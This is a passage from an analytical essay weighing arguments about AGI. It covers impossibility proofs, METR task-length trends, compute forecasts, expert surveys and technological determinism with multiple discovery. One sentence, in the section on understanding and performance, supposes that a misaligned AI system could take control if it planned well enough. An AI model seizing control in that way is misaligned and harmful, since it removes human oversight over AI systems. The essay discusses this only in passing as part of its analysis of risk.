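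The proof that Dr Ingenia can't do this efficiently works by contradiction. It uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which starts with strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would reveal the first case, and repeated failure would point to the second.

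But Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling these cases apart is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for all of them. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The proof therefore assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast method. Strictly, it makes the slightly stronger assumption that they have no fast method even if the computer can make random choices. Most complexity theorists believe both assumptions, but neither has been proved.

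Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs vastly from a human mind, and that claims that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future are false.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the informal description of the proof concerns the distribution of human behaviour, while the formal proof requires a method that works for any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for instance, mostly obey the rules of chess. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists had known in much the same form since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is too hard to learn.

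To show this, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same reasoning "proves" that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks already do. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Neural networks succeeded on ImageNet partly because their design suited natural images, and a design might similarly suit human behaviour.

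One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including codes designed to be unbreakable, so their behaviour must include patterns no machine can learn. Guerzhoy replies that people do such calculations with pen and paper, and that learning their behaviour may become much easier if the data include the written steps. His objection defeats the proof as it stands, though he does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour.

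The limit on program length is another weakness. Hirahara notes that in the hard cases, school algebra is enough to find some rule that fits the data, but it is hard to decide whether a short program would also fit. In those cases, an engineer with more memory could use the longer rule. Even a sound proof would concern machines that behave like people, whereas AGI only has to perform as well as they do. A machine that proved a theorem no human could prove would not be behaving like a person, but that would hardly count against its intelligence.

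### Does the October 2026 refutation matter?

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a computer looks for values of n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. According to the hypothesis, the time required grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new algorithms take time 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), which grows slightly more slowly.

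The refutation does not affect the intractability proof, because Hirahara's theorem does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the new algorithms are still far from polynomial time. The refutation would only slightly change a precise estimate of how long Dr Ingenia would need. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the old hypothesis survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker one from 1990. The refutation has also had no practical effect so far. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this type would not beat the best older methods on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

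Whether P equals NP is still unknown. A proof that P = NP would remove the assumption behind the theorem. It would also mean that a polynomial-time method exists for finding short programs that fit a set of data, which is close to the opposite of what van Rooij and colleagues concluded.

### Understanding and performance

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, copies out the answers the rules prescribe, and passes them back. He seems fluent to the people outside, but he understands nothing. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not.

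Whoever is right, the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, because Searle set up the example that way. His argument therefore does not count against the possibility of AGI, which depends on what a machine can do. Landgrebe and Smith, by contrast, deny that a machine could ever give such answers.

Most of the later premises also require only performance. A company that wants to replace its programmers needs working software, and a machine can help design its successor whether or not it has experiences. A misaligned system could take control if it planned and acted well enough. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) responds to people who dismiss AI safety research because nobody understands consciousness, arguing that many of the dangers do not involve it. Consciousness does matter to the outcome premise, since a future full of machines that can suffer would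 be much worse than one full of machines that feel nothing, even if both were equally rich.

### Has it already happened?

Four academics argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that the question is out of date. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the article as the product of a year of discussion between specialists in philosophy, computing, linguistics and data science. They hold that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

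The evidence quoted in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* starts with Turing's test, in which judges converse by text and guess whether they are talking to a person. In March 2025 judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Language models have also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems, and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments then confirmed.

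The range of these achievements is impressive, and it is better evidence than the Turing test. A machine can't be more human than a human, so a score above the human one mostly shows what judges expect a person to sound like. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the article, objects that the article's argument slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and that the question itself is the bigger problem. The slip matters because a system can be general, handling many kinds of problem, and still do worse than capable people at many of them, as today's systems do.

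Another objection is that language models and people are not comparable black boxes. We know that engineers built the models and trained them to predict text, whereas human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which we get the concept of intelligence. This may be a reason not to call the models intelligent, but it does not identify any task that a machine will never be able to do.

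## Will AI keep improving until it reaches human level?

A human-level machine could be possible and still be centuries away. No law of nature guarantees that current research will produce one sooner, so defenders of the progress premise extrapolate from past trends. The strength of their argument depends on which trend they choose and their reasons for expecting it to continue.

### Kurzweil and Modis

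As Fisher and Severini explain, Ray Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and then a plateau. In his account, a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, and each S-curve is steeper than the last, so together they add up to exponential growth. His model is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and he extends the pattern back to the Big Bang.

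Kurzweil thought it unlikely that the curve would become vertical, although the word "singularity" suggests it, and he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he preferred an equation in which the level of technology A grows at the rate dA/dt = kA log A. Its solution, A = exp(c·e^(kt)), grows faster than any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

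Theodore Modis, who expects all growth under competition to level off, thinks the whole cascade is the first half of one large S-curve. He collected 28 milestones in the history of the universe, including the formation of galaxies, the invention of agriculture and the internet. He assumed that they were equally important, and that a milestone added more complexity the sooner the next one followed. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he fits an exponential and an S-curve to this record. They fit about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the latest point. The exponential puts the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve puts the next two in 2033 and 2078.

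Modis counts no new milestone in some 25 years and concludes that the exponential has failed. His conclusion depends on his standard for a milestone, which is something on the scale of the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Someone who thought today's AI met that standard would reach a different conclusion, and would have found a milestone years before the S-curve predicts one. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter warned in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that one has to be wary of how Kurzweil selects his data. The warning also applies to Modis, who uses much of the same data.

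Forecasts based on S-curves have also predicted levelling off too early. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72% of the population. In the United States, use later reached about 92% and was still rising. Modis had called the forecast notional, and Fisher and Severini don't treat it as a serious scientific failure. But internet use should have been easier to forecast than the abilities of machines, because it can't exceed 100% of the population and machine abilities have no known ceiling.

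A simple example shows why early data cannot settle the matter. Suppose an ability starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. If it has a ceiling K, an S-curve gives its level after t years as K/(1 + (K − 1)·2^(−t)).

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

The three curves differ by about 3% after five years, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI, but after fifteen years the highest is more than thirty times the lowest. For similar reasons, *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes that it is almost impossible to estimate a reliable date for a singularity from past growth.

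Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. The progress premise requires only that AI reach human level before it levels off, so the premise could be true even if Modis is right about the shape of the curve. We can't determine from a record of cosmic milestones whether AI will get that far.

### Task length, mathematics and cost

Measurements of AI itself are more useful. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They pay skilled professionals to complete tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long each task takes. For each AI model they then fit a curve of the form

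P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". It measures how hard a task the model can do, and not how long the model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

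The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range of the tests, and METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

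METR considered fitting an S-curve to these data but decided not to, because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because small changes in the early data would move the curve's ceiling enormously, as in the table above.

Small differences in the doubling time also change the forecast greatly. Suppose AI can do six-hour tasks now. If the horizon doubles every five months, in five years it will reach about 24,600 hours, or twelve years of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach a little over one year of full-time work. Either would be remarkable, but only if the trend continues and the tasks represent human work in general.

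METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with allowance for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily, which makes the recent part of the trend easier to interpret than the early part.

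*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest report, adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America summarises the report as showing that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where judgement matters. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier that month, METR (2026) had judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the company's Fable 5.1, but specifically on tasks with checkable results.

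AI has improved even faster in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 contains the hardest of them. When Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Researchers can't use a saturated test to tell whether progress is continuing, so they now have to use problems that no person has solved.

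AI is also getting cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies from test to test. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than eighteen months later, 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate. Lower prices let developers run more attempts and longer reasoning for the same money, and they give far more people access to abilities that only the best models used to have. They don't show that the best models are getting smarter.

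### The biological anchors forecast

None of these trends shows how far away human level is. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the distance in computation. She started with several guesses at how much computation it would take to train an AGI. Some were based on the computing power of the human brain, and one on the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average of these "biological anchors". Then she estimated how quickly "effective compute" (the computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) was growing, and worked out when it would be enough. Her central estimate for AGI fell in the 2050s.

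Six years later, Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Cotra had correctly predicted that huge data centres would drive progress, but she had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Her main error was assuming that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient. She had relied mainly on a single study of image classifiers and then lowered its estimate. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as image classification. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

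The time needed to close the gap depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. By a rough calculation, closing it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Alexander finds it encouraging for forecasting that correcting one or two of Cotra's inputs would have produced a very good forecast. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. A reader of Alexander's blog suspected that social pressure had influenced her forecast, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little room for such adjustments, because there was only one study of algorithmic progress to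 use.

The first objection is more serious. Researchers have now measured how quickly effective compute grows, but nobody knows how much an AGI requires, because nobody has built one. The revised date of 2030 combines the measured growth rate with a guess about the compute required. This is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but gives little basis for confidence in any one of them.

### How long the growth can continue

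More computation contributed a factor of about 3.6 to the 10.7-fold yearly growth. Developers get more computation by spending more, buying better chips and training for longer, and none of these can grow at that rate indefinitely. Five more years of 3.6-fold growth would require training runs about 600 times as large as today's.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in 2024, estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. Electric power set the tightest limit, at around 2 × 10²⁹ operations. The supply of chips would allow about 9 × 10²⁹, and the supply of data about 2 × 10³⁰. The power limit is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, it would reach that limit just over seven years after GPT-4's training in 2022, at about the end of the decade. These estimates are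 two years old and highly uncertain, but they suggest that physical limits are more likely to constrain growth in the 2030s than next year.

Money could run out before AI reaches human level. Alexander, answering readers at Astral Codex Ten, guessed that a collapse in AI investment would delay progress by only a year or two. He reasoned that Google would survive, hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply, and that China would carry on if American companies gave up. A reader replied that investment in new chip factories would also stop, so the amount of computing power added each year would no longer grow.

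If training runs stopped growing and algorithms still improved threefold a year, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 26. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A collapse that lasted many years would therefore be a much larger setback than Alexander's guess suggests, although it would not end progress.

Even forecasters who expect AGI early foresee some slowing. Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they expect growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow, before accounting for any help from AI in AI research.

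Data is a different kind of limit. Fisher and Severini cite Acemoglu, who argues that AI trained on human behaviour will not do better than people. They also cite evidence of "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output get worse. These objections are strong for systems that only imitate text, but weaker for mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that a computer marks correct. This method, reinforcement learning, is behind much of the recent progress in both fields, but it is hard to use when nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

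The supply of good ideas may also limit progress. Fisher and Severini describe findings that research productivity across many fields has been halving about every 13 years. Societies can offset this decline by employing more researchers, but constant progress then takes ever more effort, and AI companies can't double their staff forever. AI that does research could make up the difference, but then the progress premise starts to depend on the self-improvement premise.

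### The record of forecasters

For most of the past two years, people who misjudged AI progress usually underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen.

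In August 2025, Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

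Forecasters did better in other comparisons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. The AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that measurable progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised this to about 75% in July 2026.

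Todd's evidence counts against dismissing short timelines as hype, but his examples are not independent. He says he went wrong mainly because he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and one such surprise can make forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue wrong together. His evidence also does not show that forecasts put AGI too late, because nearly all the questions he cites concern test scores and sales.

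### What the surveys can tell us

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts on when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so the answers bear on the progress premise and not on whether people will choose to stop developing AI.

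Bostrom relied on this survey, among others, in 2014. Interest in the subject clearly affected who answered. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 29% among the 100 most cited AI researchers and 10% among members of a Greek AI association. Yet the median date for a 50% chance was 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most cited researchers, a small gap for such different groups. This suggests that the choice of groups did not distort the result very much, although the 71 highly cited researchers who did not reply might have answered differently. The averages also leave out anyone who answered "never", including 16.5% of respondents on the question about a 90% chance.

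Katja Grace and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 people replied. That was only about 15% of those invited, so those who replied may still have been unusually interested in the question. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the same survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 2047 and 2116 dates should be close, and the 69-year gap shows that respondents had no settled view.

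Todd reports that in the next round of the survey, in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an outstanding mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, under Levent Alpoge's guidance in November 2026. Publishing at AI conferences evidently does not make someone good at predicting AI, so a survey of people who do is weak evidence for a late date as well as for an early one.

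### Whether language models need another breakthrough

A trend can also end because the method behind it reaches its limits. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport says that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, they are "many, many key technical innovations away". He thinks larger language models will not be nearly enough, and he calls the hope that the models will invent what is missing an old trope that lets people avoid the technical details. He also points out that many of AI's successes, including self-driving cars and programs that win at games, have little to do with language models.

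Newport does not name the missing innovations in that essay, so it is hard to check whether researchers are making progress on them. His claim is also about superintelligence, and AGI might need fewer innovations. The best evidence for his view is that models have improved most on tasks where a computer can mark the answer, which suit reinforcement learning, and less on tasks that require judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the tasks AI can reliably do inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and that at OpenAI their length is growing much more slowly.

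On the other hand, people have been predicting for years that the current approach would stall, yet Alexander finds only two breaks in the trends so far, and both were accelerations. The size of training runs began growing faster around 2010, and the length of tasks AI could complete began growing faster around 2024, when developers had models spend more computation on reasoning before they answered. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, though from different starting levels. If this growth continues, AI will still reach human level at the tasks where it is now behind, but later.

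Even if AGI needs a breakthrough, it could still be near. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's date was too late because people would probably find better methods before the 2050s if the existing ones were going to take that long. The 2024 change involved both a new method and an increase in scale. But nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea, so a forecast that depends on one should be much less certain than one that extends an existing trend.

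METR's new tasks are one way to test Newport's view. If models can soon design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, it will be harder to argue that present methods can't produce judgement. Newport's case will be much stronger if models still can't do this after the length of the tasks they can complete has doubled several more times.

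## Do inventions arrive whatever people choose?

Even if present methods can reach human-level AI, somebody still has to use them. The development premise is that somebody will. People usually defend it on one of two grounds. One is that rivalry leaves companies and states no choice. The other is that technology follows a fixed path, so people decide who makes an invention but not whether anyone makes it.

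The idea that technology follows a fixed path is part of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. Someone can accept either claim without the other. For example, a historian might think that the printing press remade Europe and also that its invention was a lucky accident. Only the first claim, that technology develops by its own logic, supports the development premise.

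### Hard and soft determinism

Hard determinists hold that this logic is enough, whatever laws, beliefs or institutions a society has. Soft determinists think that technology pushes people in certain directions, but that institutions affect how strongly. The economist Robert Heilbroner, a soft determinist, argued in his 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?" that inventions come in a nearly fixed sequence, since several people often make the same one at once and hardly anyone makes one far ahead of its time. But he thought machines drove history mainly in one period, after capitalism had set technical change loose and before societies had learned to direct it. The political theorist Langdon Winner compared people to sleepwalkers who let technology rearrange their lives without examining it. If he was right, people could choose differently by paying attention.

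The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, proposed "technological momentum" as a middle position. People can easily shape a technological system while it is young. As it grows, factories, trained staff and investors come to depend on it, and changing its course becomes harder. By this account, AI was much easier to redirect in 2015 than it is now. But this momentum builds up from past choices, and strong enough opposition can still stop an established system.

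Only hard determinism implies fatalism about AI. Barnett and colleagues come close to hard determinism when they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, "regardless of what choices we make now", although they add that this is true "to a first approximation".

### The technological completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom makes a more careful claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture gives no date. It also concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so it implies, for example, that people will learn to fly by some method. If the conjecture is true, and AGI is possible and counts as an important basic capability,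 people will eventually have it unless development effectively stops.

The condition is about development in general. Suppose the world's governments permanently banned work on AGI while medicine, energy and everything else kept improving. Development would not have ceased, so if the conjecture is true, people would build AGI anyway. A lasting ban would refute the conjecture, so anyone who uses the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming what they are trying to prove. Bostrom himself has long recommended speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which would make no sense if the order of invention were fixed.

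### Simultaneous inventions

The best-known evidence for a fixed path is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. The 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?", by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 cases, including calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both proposed. Four decades later, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, the sociologist Robert Merton called such multiples "in principle the dominant pattern" in science and said that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need special explanation. He thought many of these would have become multiples, but researchers often drop their work when they learn that somebody has beaten them.

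Barnett and colleagues add three inventions:

- **Aluminium smelting.** In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and separated out the metal with an electric current. Neither knew of the other's work.
- **The jet engine.** Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April.
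- **The telephone.** On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that a patent application would follow, for an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's papers fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth.

These cases are good evidence that an individual inventor is replaceable. If Hall had died in 1885, people would still have had his process in 1886.

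But the inventors in each pair had the same problem, the same knowledge and similar tools. Bell and Gray were both trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire by giving each its own tone, and telegraph companies would have paid well for that. Historians still argue about whether Bell learned something from Gray's filing. Hall and Héroult could read the same published chemistry, at a time when dynamos had made electricity cheap enough for industrial smelting. So we can learn little from these cases about a society that has no interest in the problem or forbids the work.

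### The inventions nobody made

A list of multiples can include only things that somebody invented. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, makes this point in *Technocalvinism*, his October 2025 reply to Barnett and colleagues. His example is Roman concrete. It was extremely durable, but builders lost the recipe for nearly two thousand years. If the Romans had never invented it, he argues, nobody today would know that anything was missing.

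The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had a simple model that suggests how much a list might miss. A thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. The chance that exactly k men reach for any given apple is about e⁻¹/k!, which gives these numbers:

| Men reaching for the same apple | Apples |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

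Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three, fairly close to the numbers in the table. If discovery works like this, a society can produce many multiples and still miss more than a third of the discoveries it could have made.

The model is crude, because some discoveries are much easier to spot than others and nobody has a complete record of multiples. It also supports the determinist in one way, because apples that everyone misses stay on the tree. If another thousand men reach at random in each generation, 37% of the apples remain after one generation, 14% after two and less than 1% after five. A discovery can therefore become almost certain in the long run, even though its date is a matter of luck, but only if people keep trying to make it.

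### Societies that developed apart

Isolated societies are better evidence in one respect, because they can't have read the same research. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the ancestors of the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that both societies had irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, currency, dyed cotton, monumental stone buildings, tax-collecting bureaucracies and professional armies. Writing appeared on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. They infer from these similarities that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

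Farming is the most convincing case, because people began it independently in several parts of the world. Other items on the list are weaker. The Aztecs and the Spanish both used zero, for instance, but the Spanish got it from India by way of the Arab world. Peoples across Europe, Asia and North Africa borrowed from one another for thousands of years, so their civilisations are closer to one independent case than to a dozen. Australia, which was largely cut off for even longer than the Americas, had neither writing nor metalworking when Europeans settled there. A determinist can reasonably reply that small populations invent slowly, but then the pace of invention depends on how people live.

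Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built a causeway at Cobá that ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows or handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He concludes that either societies choose what to pursue or they sometimes fail to invent the best technology for a problem.

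He may be too quick to call the cart the best technology. A llama is much weaker than an ox, and Inca roads included flights of steps, so a cart might have been of little use in the Andes. If so, people still adopted what was useful to them, but knowing how a wheel works was not enough, because its usefulness depended on their animals, terrain and available labour.

Knowledge can also disappear. Drago notes that Greek craftsmen built a mechanical device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody made machines of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD. A gap of some 1,500 years is compatible with a fixed order of invention, but it contradicts the claim that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist.

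### Could anything count against the thesis?

A determinist could object that Drago judges too early, since wheels are now common in Mexico City and engineers have finally learned how to make Roman concrete. Drago replies that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, because any missing invention might still turn up later. He also distinguishes diffusion from invention. Europeans brought carts to Mexico, which does not show that the Aztecs would have built their own.

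Drago makes a similar charge against the narrower claim that nobody can forgo a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages. If people leave a technology undeveloped, defenders of the claim can always say that the technology's advantages weren't decisive. The claim can't have a counterexample if the only test of a decisive advantage is whether people built the technology.

Both complaints are fair, but a determinist could answer them by setting a deadline, as Borretti does, and by judging a technology's advantages without looking at whether anyone built it. For example, the determinist claim that somebody will build AGI by 2045 even if most governments try to stop it could turn out to be false, and it would need much more support than a list of nineteenth-century patents.

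A separate objection is that rare events change the course of history. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, there might have been a nuclear war and no AI industry. If history contains many such moments, even worlds that begin alike should develop differently, because each delay or lucky break affects what people can invent next.

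Bostrom's conjecture allows for a nuclear war, which might effectively end technological development. The effect of smaller events is harder to judge. If many people are ready to make the same invention, losing one of them causes only a short delay. The jet engine, for example, would probably have arrived at about the same time without Whittle. But an event that affects everyone in a field at once, such as a long collapse in funding, leaves no one ready to take over. The objection is therefore stronger against confident dates than against the claim that people will eventually succeed.

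### The paired results of 2026

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood since 1999, looks like a perfect case of multiple discovery. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both found refutations on 16 October 2026, and that the two papers give the same running time. Natalya Samoilova's *OpenAI and Anthropic Models Simultaneously Refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026), a report for the Russian science site N + 1, describes the results as independent. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, but these were follow-ups to a result that was already public.

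The companies may not have copied each other, but they had much in common. Both train large language models on much the same published mathematics, both use reinforcement learning, and, as Borretti noted, they hire from each other. If either company had closed in September, the other would still have refuted the hypothesis in October, but if nobody had built large language models, the hypothesis might have gone unrefuted for decades more. The episode is therefore strong evidence that one company's restraint would have changed little, but weak evidence about what would have happened if the whole field had developed differently.

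Another pair of proofs shows how shared tools can produce a multiple. In July 2026 two teams solved the same problem in quantum cryptography. Each found an efficient way to encrypt a message so that nobody can split it into two usable copies, without relying on unproven assumptions. Scientific American's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports that they submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, had both heard the question at the same institute earlier that month, and both gave it to the same new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan checked and redirected the model every two hours, while Sahai and his co-author Prabhanjan Ananth used a system that has models propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years before,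 so the new model probably explains the timing. Ananth said he had been preparing for such an overlap, because "everybody has access to it".

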